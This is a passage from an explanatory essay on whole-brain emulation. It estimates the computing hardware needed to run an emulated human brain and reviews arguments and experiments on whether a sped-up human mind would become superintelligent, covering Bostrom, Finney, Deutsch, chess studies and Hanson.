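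Memory has to hold the current state of every synapse. The same summary puts this at 1 to 3 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), regardless of how fast the emulation runs. The chips must also read that memory quickly enough. Suppose a program reads 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses at every step. To run in real time, it must read 27 billion gigabytes a second, which would take about nine million Nvidia H100 AI chips.

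Nearly all of that reading is wasted, because in any tenth of a millisecond most synapses receive no spike. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the previous spike. This saves much computation as well as memory traffic. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the saving shrinks in large, densely connected, highly active networks, and that detailed neuron models, which change continuously, are hard to run this way.

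Communication is the hardest of the three to fix by buying more hardware, since every additional chip has to exchange messages with the others. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded from scaling tests that memory access and communication, rather than computation, limit a human-scale simulation. The LineShine run is consistent with this. Feng and colleagues used 18,432 of the machine's nodes, with a combined theoretical peak of about 2.2 exaflops, and sustained 24.44 petaflops, or about 1% of that peak. The average message was 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

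These problems have also been getting worse. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, that compounds to about 59,000 times the processing speed, but only 110 times the memory bandwidth and 29 times the bandwidth between chips. If the trend continues, new hardware will do more to make brain models larger and more detailed than to make them faster.

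### An estimate for present-day chips

An analysis posted on an online forum in 2026 combines these requirements and estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips and could run at most about five times as fast as a person. The author says that an AI model wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, so the numbers are worth checking.

Most of the inputs match their source. The 0.1-millisecond step and the neuron model come from the more complex of Zanichelli and colleagues' two scenarios, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and its synapses weaken and recover with use. The initial totals, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and 2.7 petabytes, also match the published summary. The forum analysis adds long-term plasticity, which Zanichelli and colleagues left out. This roughly doubles both totals, and the analysis then reduces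 them with event-driven updates and less precise arithmetic.

After those savings, memory determines the number of chips. The analysis's estimate is 3.5 petabytes, which would take about 44,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. The lower figures of 10,000 and 20,000 chips depend on engineers also being able to delete a large share of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and it is a lot to assume for a copy of a particular person.

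The forum analysis rightly uses a lower estimate of computing power than its source. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the computing needs of a human brain with the capacity of Colossus, an AI cluster whose 100,000 H100 chips could in theory exceed 100 exaflops. But H100s reach such speeds only on the dense matrix arithmetic that AI models use. For the irregular arithmetic of a brain model, the forum analysis assumes 67 trillion operations per second per chip, which would give the same cluster less than seven exaflops.

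The two also disagree about how much computation event-driven updates would save. Zanichelli and colleagues expect them to cut the total by several orders of magnitude, while the forum analysis assumes a factor of 10 to 50. The smaller saving is more plausible for this model. According to the forum analysis, updating the neurons is about 2% of the original work and has to continue at every step. Even if synapses required no computation, the total could fall only about fiftyfold.

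The speedup is limited to five by the number of neurons each chip has to handle. With 20,000 chips, each has 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At a speedup of 5, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves time for synapses and messages. At a speedup of 10, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron updates. Someone who could afford more chips could exceed this limit. Ten times as many chips would cut the neuron updates to about one microsecond, and network latency would become the main obstacle somewhere below a speedup of 100.

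Five times brain speed looks optimistic for 20,000 chips, however. The analysis treats event-driven updates as solving the memory bandwidth problem, but by its own figures, the synapses of a brain running in real time would still generate about 11 petabytes of memory traffic a second. The chips could move at most 60 petabytes a second, and only 10 to 30% of that (6 to 18 petabytes) when the data are scattered. That allows 0.5 to 1.5 times brain speed, or up to about three times if engineers delete enough synapses.

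In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons also estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 chips. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Schons assumes the simplest possible neurons, while the forum analysis assumes much more detailed ones.

### Speeds that simulations have reached

No simulation at human scale has come close to five times brain speed. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes the best-known one, from Fudan University in Shanghai. The team used MRI scans of one of its members to lay out 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The commonly quoted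 speed of 1/120 of real time is the slowest of the team's results.

The model was also much simpler than an emulation would be. It used steps of 1 millisecond, which caused errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages within one simulated second. It had no synaptic delays and no learning, and its neurons averaged at most 1,000 inputs, while a real neuron can have 10,000. But the hardware was limited too, as each chip had only 16 gigabytes of memory, a fifth of what an H100 has. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to chips waiting for messages from one another, a delay that better networks and programs could reduce.

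The LineShine results give some reason for optimism about speed, since they show that more hardware makes a brain simulation faster until each machine has too little to do. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, it ran nearly four times as fast. When they doubled the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 for a model half the size, the gain was much smaller, because there was no longer enough computation to keep the processors busy while messages travelled.

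Simulations of small pieces of brain already run faster than real time. Senk and colleagues compare a decade of work on one model, which represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface and has about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In 2014, simulating one second took several minutes. A system first reached real time in 2019, and in 2023 a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran the model 20 times faster than real time. Senk and colleagues think 100 times faster than real time is plausible for specialised digital hardware. Ordinary graphics chips take at least 2.5 microseconds to start each piece of work, and one widely used simulator starts four per step, which alone limits it to about 10 times faster than real time.

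| Model | Neurons | Hardware | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/119 to 1/65 |
| Patch of cortex (Senk and colleagues) | About 100,000 | One graphics card | 3.7 |
| Patch of cortex (Senk and colleagues) | About 100,000 | 35 reprogrammable chips | 20 |
| Scaled-down patch of cortex (Senk and colleagues) | Reduced to fit | One BrainScaleS wafer | 10,000 |

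A human brain has about 860,000 times as many neurons as this patch of cortex. Adding chips in proportion might not be enough to run a whole-brain model at the same speed, because its signals would have further to travel and because a whole brain has long-range connections, absent from the patch, that make it hard to divide among chips.

### Electronic circuits that act like neurons

The last row of the table comes from BrainScaleS, a machine developed by researchers in Heidelberg. Instead of calculating in steps, it has a small electronic circuit for each neuron, in which a voltage rises and decays as it would across a real cell's membrane. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) calls this "physical modeling". The circuits run about 10,000 times faster than biology because their transistors and capacitors charge and discharge that much more quickly. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on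 Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) gives a factor of 1,000 for the machine's successor, BrainScaleS-2.

This is strong evidence against treating five, or even 100, as a general limit. The budget of 100/S microseconds no longer applies when there are no steps to synchronise. Other designs may be even faster. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes a network whose shortest connections have an average delay of about 11 nanoseconds, roughly ten thousand times shorter than a delay of 0.1 milliseconds in the brain. The designers chose that delay partly to make spikes easy to measure, and could shorten it.

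The difficulty is size. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) reports that one BrainScaleS wafer holds up to 180,000 neurons but only 40 million synapses, or about 220 per neuron, so Senk and colleagues could report only a scaled-down version of the cortex model for it. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 2.5 million such wafers. The wafers would also have to exchange spikes 10,000 times faster than brain regions do, so a biological delay of 5 milliseconds would become half a microsecond. Light travels 150 metres in that time, which is probably enough, but the latency of a modern network would take up the whole half microsecond.

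Analogue circuits also vary slightly from one to the next and are harder to change than software. If a faithful copy turned out to need a chemical process that the circuits left out, engineers might have to design and manufacture new chips.

### Simpler models of the brain

Engineers could instead reduce the amount of computation. If leaky integrate-and-fire neurons turned out to be good enough, updating a neuron would take perhaps a hundredth of the operations that a detailed model needs. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to perform the brain's tasks. Roughly 15 H100s can do that, even on irregular arithmetic, and they can sit next to each other in a rack. But a program could perform those tasks by a more efficient method without emulating anyone's brain.

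Some of the savings in current simulations would not carry over to a real person's brain. Feng and colleagues cut memory use to about a fifth by not storing synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, their program regenerates the same connections from a random seed. This works because the connections are random and never change. A copy of a person needs that person's own synapses, which change with learning, so the computer must store them. The benchmark that Senk and colleagues review has a similar weakness, because replacing each synaptic strength with the average for its type doesn't change the measured activity. Hardware that runs this benchmark quickly might not be as fast when simulating a brain that can learn.

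### Limits of current hardware and limits of physics

Most of the obstacles so far are limits of current machines. No law of physics fixes a chip's memory at 80 gigabytes or a network's latency at half a microsecond. The delay in starting work on a graphics chip results from design choices, and even the 0.1-millisecond step comes from the software.

Energy is a harder problem. Senk and colleagues report that BrainScaleS uses at most 12 nanojoules for each spike that arrives at a synapse, the lowest figure in their comparison. At that rate, if each of 100 trillion synapses received one spike a second, an emulation running at normal speed would use 1.2 megawatts. Power rises in proportion to speed. At 1,000 times normal speed, the emulation would use 1.2 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and at a million times it would use about a third of the world's electricity. A brain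 uses at least ten thousand times less energy for each spike a synapse receives. Much more efficient hardware must therefore be possible, but nobody knows how to build it at this scale.

The speed of light limits the size of any computer running a fast emulation. At a speedup of a million, delays of 1 to 5 milliseconds between brain regions become 1 to 5 nanoseconds, in which light travels between 30 centimetres and 1.5 metres. The computer could therefore not be much bigger than a person. Even if it were as efficient as a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, it would give off 20 megawatts of heat from that small space. At a speedup of 10,000, the same efficiency would mean only 200 kilowatts, and the computer could be tens of metres across. Bostrom's slower example needs far better chips and networks than exist now, while the faster one would also come close to the physical limits on size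 and cooling.

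## What extra thinking time can and cannot do

Suppose engineers overcame these limits and ran an emulation at ten thousand times brain speed. It would have more than a year to think for each hour that passed outside. Many people who doubt that this would amount to superintelligence accept the arithmetic, but they argue that some problems need a better mind, and that even a thousand years of thinking would not give a mind the abilities it lacks to solve them.

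### The fast-thinking dog

In his 1993 essay, Vinge classed sped-up human minds as only weakly superhuman and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give a sped-up dog mind any human insight. He thought the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, so his doubt was about speed alone.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that machines will probably exceed human intelligence but doubts that fast hardware will make intelligence grow explosively. A faster dog, he writes, is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. This second point is weaker against an emulation than against an AI built from scratch, because a scan of an adult brain would copy the experience and training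 too. A fast emulation could also keep learning quickly wherever it didn't have to wait for the outside world.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has done the experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and patient teaching has helped people with learning disabilities learn much more than experts once expected. A dog's brain is a neural network much like a human's, so a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. One could object that language and similar abilities depend on brain structures that dogs largely lack. Yampolskiy answers that some people missing most of their brain tissue think almost normally, which suggests that brain structures are more flexible than they seem. He regards Walsh's argument as speculation until someone can test it on an accurate digital dog.

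The chess-playing dog is also speculation. People with missing brain tissue still have human brains, so their recovery is little evidence of what a dog's brain could become. Yampolskiy also compares the dog to the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran fast enough. A faster 286 could indeed do this, but only with speech-recognition software, which programmers had to write.

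Even if Walsh is right about dogs, the analogy extends to people only if some higher kind of mind would stand to humans as humans stand to dogs, which is the point in dispute. We know what dogs are missing because we can do things they can't, but nobody has observed a higher mind. In an email discussion collected as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Vinge expected the gap between such a mind and a human to be about as large as the one between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Merely speeding up uploaded people, Vinge wrote, would keep them within "the compass of the original blueprint". The programmer Hal Finney questioned a similar comparison with insects, pointing out that they probably don't understand anything in our sense, yet predict humans well enough for their own purposes, as when butterflies avoid us. People might likewise predict some of what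 a higher mind would do without following most of its thoughts. Neither writer had evidence about how such a mind would work. The analogy illustrates the belief that human thought has a ceiling, but gives little independent reason to hold it.

The dog argument also sets a higher standard than Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence, which compares a mind only with the best human ones. The equivalent question about dogs is whether an ordinary dog with a thousand years to practise would outdo the cleverest normal dog at the things dogs do, and it very likely would. The argument may therefore be a good reason to doubt that speed alone would produce Vinge's strong superhumanity or Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but it has much less bearing on whether a fast human could surpass all the slow ones.

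### An average person and general relativity

Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, recalled objecting that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. Finney proposed testing this by giving somebody of average intelligence hard problems from the entrance tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, with no time limit.

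Yampolskiy notes that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would get a higher score. But a timed test measures both how hard a problem someone can solve and how many problems they can finish before time runs out. Finney's test would separate the two. Extra time lets a slow worker reach the later questions, but it may not help someone who has already spent an hour on the last question without seeing a pattern.

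Such a person may lack a method, and a good method can help more than a large speedup. For example, putting a million names in alphabetical order by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting short lists and then merging them takes about 20 million. The better method is therefore equivalent to a 25,000-fold speedup, and its advantage grows with the length of the list. An emulation running at ten thousand times brain speed with the poor method would finish later than an ordinary person with the good one.

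Given centuries, an average person might well think of merging lists. General relativity is a much harder case. Einstein worked on it, with interruptions, for about eight years, and needed his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to point out the right kind of geometry. He clearly needed a long time, but nobody knows whether a long time would have been enough for someone without his abilities. Many people would share Finney's judgement, but it isn't based on any experiment. It also applies only to average people, and engineers could copy an exceptional physicist instead.

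### The universality argument

The theory of computation seems to offer a way round all of this. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed list of rules. Some of these machines are universal: with the right instructions on its tape, a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, that includes everything anyone could work out by a mechanical procedure. A person with a pencil can follow the rules as well, which leads to the following argument:

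1. A Turing machine could compute whatever any mind does.
2. A person with enough paper, time and patience can do anything that a Turing machine can.
3. If the person runs fast enough, there will be enough time.
4. So a fast enough person could do whatever any mind can do, even a superintelligent one.

Bostrom (1997) argued a version of this in *Genius dogs*, a post to an email list. Setting aside the physicist Roger Penrose's claim that brains do something no computer can, he argued that even dogs could perform at the level of a genius and described how.

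Trainers teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Engineers then upload the dogs' brains to an enormous computer, which shows each dog symbols from a virtual tape by stimulating its optic nerve and reads the answer from its motor nerves. The instructions are on the tape, so the dogs don't have to remember them. Any dog will eventually get bored and make mistakes, but the twenty won't all get bored at the same moment. The system therefore takes the majority's answer and gives a virtual electric shock to any dog that disagrees. Together the dogs run a "universal intelligence algorithm" or simulate the brain of an uploaded human genius.

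Finney objected that the recipe takes a superintelligent program for granted. A computer could run that program much better than a pack of dogs could, so he thought the interesting question was how hard it would be to write. He also objected that the dogs themselves would not be superintelligent, because the intelligence would belong to the program they were running. He was drawing on a debate about the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some of Searle's critics hold that the whole system understands Chinese, though the person inside does not. Bostrom wrote again the next day and agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and that building it would be useless.

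A person could likewise work through a superintelligent program by hand, one symbol at a time, without understanding any of the results.

Emulated people running a mind's program by hand would also need far more speed than anyone proposes. At one operation a second, a person would take 32 million years to run one second of a mind that needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain's tasks. A millionfold speedup would cut that to 32 years. The computer running the emulation would do at least 10¹⁵ operations for every one the emulated person completed, and it could use them to run the program directly.

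If nobody had supplied the program, the person would have to find it. In principle they could try every possible program in turn, starting with the shortest. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a millionfold speedup would let them search programs only about 20 bits longer (two or three characters of text) in the same outside time.

Universality therefore shows what a person could carry out with unlimited speed and the right instructions. Whether a fast person would find those instructions depends on how well people can narrow the search by thinking, and Bostrom and Finney disagreed about this. Bostrom guessed that a universal intelligence algorithm might be short enough to memorise, perhaps consisting of a simple neural network design and a learning rule such as backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its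 errors. He suggested that an ordinary person who knew basic programming could produce a superintelligence with an arbitrarily powerful computer and less than a week of teaching.

Finney was sceptical. He asked people to imagine that a genie had given them an infinitely fast computer with unlimited memory, and to consider what program they would write first. They might let small programs compete and evolve, as the biologist Thomas Ray had done with his Tierra system. Finney thought this would probably produce a vast tangle of interacting programs that would take years to understand. It might even contain intelligent beings that the computer's owner could not recognise as intelligent.

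Later progress in AI partly supports Bostrom. Engineers still train leading AI systems with backpropagation, and its core fits on a page. But researchers needed decades of experiments to learn how to use it well, and enormous amounts of human writing to train the systems on. Someone with an infinitely fast computer in 1997 would have had backpropagation but known little about how to use it.

Finney also asked, without reference to Turing machines, whether a person whose thinking ran a million times faster would be superintelligent simply by applying their own powers of reasoning. Bostrom answered yes, provided that the person was motivated enough, could cope with comparatively slow senses, and had already learned a universal intelligence algorithm. That last condition assumes most of what Finney was asking about. It also makes speed a means of building a superintelligence, as the novelist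 Charles Stross suggested in discussing Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity. In *Re: (Ir)Relevance of Transhumanity in a Strong AI Future*, Stross (1998) wrote that if minds of human quality can create a better kind of mind at all, a fast one will probably do it, and sooner than human onlookers expect.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a bolder claim about understanding as well as computation. He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, other minds might be faster or have more memory, but they could not have thoughts that we could never understand.

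In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch* (2022), Deutsch considers hardware and software separately. On hardware, he says that the brain can run any program, within limits of speed and memory, and that people can overcome those limits by using whatever technology a rival mind uses. He acknowledges that these limits are significant. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve.

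On the software side, some ideas may be beyond any human's grasp. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suspects so, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the reply from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is something no such aid could fix, part of the world cannot be explained, and Deutsch thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

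In the interview *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch explains "universal" as being able to reach any idea and criticise it. Evolution can't do this, because it improves designs in small steps and every intermediate creature has to survive. It could never have produced a defence against asteroids, which strike too rarely to affect natural selection. An aeronautical engineer can consider making wings out of paper and reject the idea without building anything. Deutsch denies that animals have this ability, however sophisticated their inborn programs are. So he and Vinge would probably agree that speeding up a dog's mind would still leave it a dog's mind. They disagree about whether there is a step above humans like the one from dogs to humans.

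Deutsch's reply to Rees leaves out the possibility that a human could check every step of an explanation and never see why it worked. Human working memory holds about four items, and a mind that could hold fifty at once might understand the same explanation fully. The human could write the other items down, but would still have to bring them back to mind a few at a time. A participant in the online discussion makes a similar point about young children, who can learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why they are doing it, and couldn't work out a rule again if they forgot it. Another participant notes that we can't confirm that humans are universal explainers, because nobody can think of an idea that no human can think of. For the same reason, Rees can't give an example of such an idea.

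Patel cited an American literacy survey in which more than a fifth of adults scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thinks that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is software, meaning their existing ideas, their interests and the culture they grew up in. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch answered that the twins might share some unmeasured trait that affects how adults treat them, perhaps at around the age of four. Patel found it hard to believe that parents in different families would all respond to a trait that researchers had never identified.

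The evidence on twins favours Patel, but for an unaltered emulation it makes little difference who is right, because a scan copies the software along with the hardware. Deutsch gives the example of a colleague, Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Nothing in Hall's brain prevents him from learning it. An emulation of Hall would have the same ability, but would be just as unlikely to learn Mandarin unless its circumstances changed. Deutsch's claim is about what people could come to understand if they cared enough and started with suitable ideas, and speeding them up would not provide the motivation or the ideas.

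### Paying people to think harder

The arguments so far don't establish how much better people do when they think for longer. *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence. The researchers gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They offered some students a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer and others 13,000 shillings, more than a typical participant's monthly income. The session took about an hour, and no student used the full 100 minutes allowed, so the problems were effectively untimed.

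The problems tested four well-known weaknesses, including base-rate neglect and anchoring. Questions about medical tests and car accidents measured base-rate neglect. To measure anchoring, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number derived from their phone number and year of birth. The problems also included the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10, but the answer is 5.

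The fourth was the Wason selection task, in which people must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Suppose each card has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and the rule is that even numbers have green backs. If the cards show 3, 8, green and brown, the right ones to turn over are the 8 and the brown card. People often turn over the green card, which can't break the rule. They do much better when the same puzzle is about checking the ages of drinkers in a bar.

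| Task | Average time, ordinary bonus | Average time, very large bonus | Correct, ordinary bonus | Correct, very large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, as percentages | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Wason task, numbers and colours | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
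| Wason task, drinkers in a bar | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |

The very large bonus made students spend 39% longer on the problems, but only the gain on the cognitive reflection test was statistically significant. The bonus did not reduce anchoring. At both levels of pay, raising the irrelevant number by ten raised the average estimate by about five. The 68 researchers and economics students whom Enke and colleagues had asked for predictions expected the very large bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

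Enke and colleagues think that effort helps when people only need to resist a tempting answer that they can easily disprove by checking it. The other problems require what Enke and colleagues call "the right way of looking at the problem", and someone who lacks it can work hard without getting any closer to a solution, as Finney would have predicted.

The experiment is a limited test of extra time, because with the bonus students spent only between 24 seconds and about three minutes more per question. But they chose to stop with plenty of time left, and most were fairly confident in answers that were often wrong. A faithful copy of one of them would have the same sense of when it had thought enough, so running it ten thousand times faster would not give it a new reason to use the extra time to reconsider.

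### Fast and slow chess

Chess allows finer measurements, because a clock limits the players' time and a computer can grade every move. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) analyzes 329,000 positions from fast games. When players had plenty of time, their moves were on average 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value) worse than the best one available. When their time had almost run out, the average rose to 136 centipawns.

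At slower speeds, extra time seems to help less. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* discusses figures that Chabris and Hearst published in 2003 on games between top grandmasters. The players made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move, and 5.02 in classical games, with about three minutes per move. A blunder generally meant a move at least one and a half pawns worse than the computer's choice. With more than six times as much thinking time, the grandmasters made about a quarter fewer blunders.

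Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial, while Gobet considers it small. Gobet argues that cutting grandmasters' time to a sixth should have hurt them more if they relied mainly on calculating ahead. But he acknowledges that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games at this level, so the full benefit of slower play may be larger.

The work of calculating ahead in chess grows quickly with depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so examining every possibility one move deeper, counting each side's moves separately, multiplies the work by 35. Six times as much time adds half a move of depth, and a million times as much adds less than four moves. Good players look much deeper than this by ignoring most possibilities, but they have to know which ones to ignore.

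Strong chess players seem to know which moves to consider mostly by recognising patterns. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how players of different strengths chose their moves. He concluded that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. Gobet later wrote a program that models how players choose which moves to consider. With 150,000 stored patterns, roughly a grandmaster's level, it generated 85% of its candidate moves by recognition and the rest by general rules.

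Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied the question using blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. If skill is mostly fast recognition, the players who are best at normal speed should also be best at blitz, where they have little time to calculate. The American Psychological Society's *Chess Masters are Quick on the Trigger* (2004) gives an average of 7.5 seconds per move and says the research suggests that split-second intuition makes a master.

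The difficulty of the position seems to matter even more. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) examined chess positions with six or fewer pieces. Computers have solved these completely, so it is certain whether a move threw away a win or a draw. The data covered 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 by top players. The difficulty of the position, measured by such things as how many of the legal moves were mistakes, predicted errors much better than the player's skill or remaining time did. However, the analysis of time used games in which each player had three minutes in total, so it covers only differences of seconds in thinking time.

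### From minutes to centuries

None of these experiments lasted longer than an afternoon, and extending their results to centuries gives implausible answers. Among the Nairobi students, each extra minute spent on a problem was associated with about one percentage point more correct answers. If that trend continued linearly, students who got 11% of the harder base-rate questions right would get them all right with another hour and a half, or about half a second for an emulation running at ten thousand times brain speed. This is unlikely, because someone who doesn't know how to combine the probabilities will probably still not know after ninety minutes.

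The one-point figure may not measure the effect of thinking for a minute longer. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of more than 80,000 moves by professional chess players, treats each move as a decision about when to stop gathering information. People who can choose when to stop tend to spend longest on the problems they find hardest, so long thinking can accompany bad answers even when it helps.

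The chess results lead to a less absurd projection. If every sixfold increase in time removed another quarter or so of the blunders, grandmasters with ten thousand times as long would make about one blunder per 1,000 moves instead of five. With a million times as long, they would make about one per 2,000. That would be a large improvement, but we can't tell from two data points whether the trend would continue that far.

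Walsh and Yampolskiy use two mathematical series to discuss gains across successive generations of self-improving AI, and the series apply equally well to successive periods of thought. If each gain is half the one before, the total (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) never reaches 2. If the gains shrink more slowly, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., the total has no limit, although it is still below 10 after ten thousand terms. The two totals are the same after two terms and still close after three, at 1.75 and 1.83, so someone with a few noisy early measurements could not tell whether progress would soon level off or go on for ever.

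The experiments also leave out learning, which may be the best use of extra time. The Nairobi students couldn't put a question aside and study probability for a year, and de Groot's amateur couldn't learn thousands of positions before choosing a move. A fast emulation could do both. If expertise consists largely of patterns learned through practice, a speedup would help much more with training than with thinking longer about one problem. At ten thousand times brain speed, ten years of practice would take less than nine hours. But many chess players practise for decades without becoming grandmasters, and nobody has shown that two hundred years would be enough.

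Whether extra thinking time helps depends on the kind of mistake. Someone who slips up in one calculation out of twenty can repeat each calculation and compare the answers. If the slips are independent, both attempts will go wrong only once in 400 times, so extra time improves accuracy. But someone who misunderstands base rates will get the same wrong answer every time, and the repetition may only make them more confident. To correct the misunderstanding, they need a book, a colleague or an experiment with a result they didn't expect.

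History is the longest test of what unaltered human brains can do. In the 1998 discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if a million years of human progress would make the world unrecognisable to us, minds that think much faster could bring about the same changes much sooner. This argument has some force, because human brains have probably changed little in the past 50,000 years, during which people went from stone tools to quantum theory. An emulation running at ten thousand times brain speed would live through 50,000 years in five. But billions of people contributed to that progress. They started with different ideas, noticed one another's mistakes and, when they died, left their work to younger people who often disagreed with them. A single emulation would have to do it all with one set of habits and blind spots, and its mind might not stay flexible, or even sane, for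 anything like that long.

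## Fatigue, ageing and choosing the best mind to copy

A mind running a million times faster than a brain would live through about 2,700 years every day. Vinge expected such a mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", which would be between 40,000 and 80,000 years for the mind itself. This estimate is generous, since no human mind has lasted much longer than 120 years. He did not explain what would cause the burnout. In a later exchange, he could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but thought that anyone who lived for a million would have to become "something greater".

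A mind might burn out because it was lonely, its memory was full, or it had become too set in its ways. Each problem would need a different remedy.

### Company and storage

Vinge imagined a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. If one of them took a minute to answer a question, the prisoner would wait almost two years for the reply. People in solitary confinement often deteriorate much sooner than that. But engineers could prevent this isolation by running other minds at the same speed. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) suggested copying people in teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand, including their friends and lovers. Each team would start together and eventually retire together.

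The team's computers would have to be close to one another, because signals take time to travel. By Hanson's figures, emulations running 256 times faster than people could meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays only if they were within about 60 kilometres of one another. At 16 million times, they would have to be within about a metre. A team of a hundred would also need a hundred times as much hardware as a lone emulation.

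Storage looks like less of a problem. Zheng and Meister's estimates of how fast people take in information and how much their synapses can hold imply that a brain would take about 1.3 million years to fill, so 80,000 years would use only about 6% of the space. These numbers are rough, and a brain might overwrite old memories long before it was full. An emulation could then stay quick and capable but remember nothing of its first few centuries.

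### Why Hanson expects minds to grow rigid

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations, assuming that engineers can copy brains and change their speed but cannot usefully redesign them beyond small adjustments. According to the book, people today are most productive between about 40 and 50, while emulations would peak at a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries. After that they would be too inflexible to compete with younger minds, and would either end or retire to a much slower speed, which costs little. On *The Jim Rutt Show*, Hanson estimated that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a person, experience roughly a century in a month and then need to retire.

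At a million times brain speed, a mind would experience three centuries in less than three hours. Hanson therefore expects minds to wear out more than a hundred times sooner than Vinge expected.

Hanson's reason comes from how complex systems adapt, not from anything specific to living tissue. In a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares brains with software, firms and legal systems, which all adapt by changing many parts that depend on one another. As a large program is adapted to new demands over the years, the changes spread throughout it and make each further change harder. Programmers can't swap these changes out the way a mechanic replaces worn parts in an old car. They sometimes report that they have stopped this decay by reorganising their code, but mostly in small, simple systems or with enormous effort. The clearest exception Hanson finds is species that live in many environments,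 which have kept adapting for millions of years even though every individual animal ages. Hanson likewise expects fresh scans of young people to replace worn-out emulations.

Readers and defenders of this idea argued about it in the comments on another Overcoming Bias post. One critic pointed out that muscle and liver cells do the same job all their lives and still decline, so the decline of brains needs no special explanation. The critic added that artificial neural networks can usually use what they already know to learn a new task. The reply was that people are the best learners we know of, yet the systems they build still become more fragile as people adapt them.

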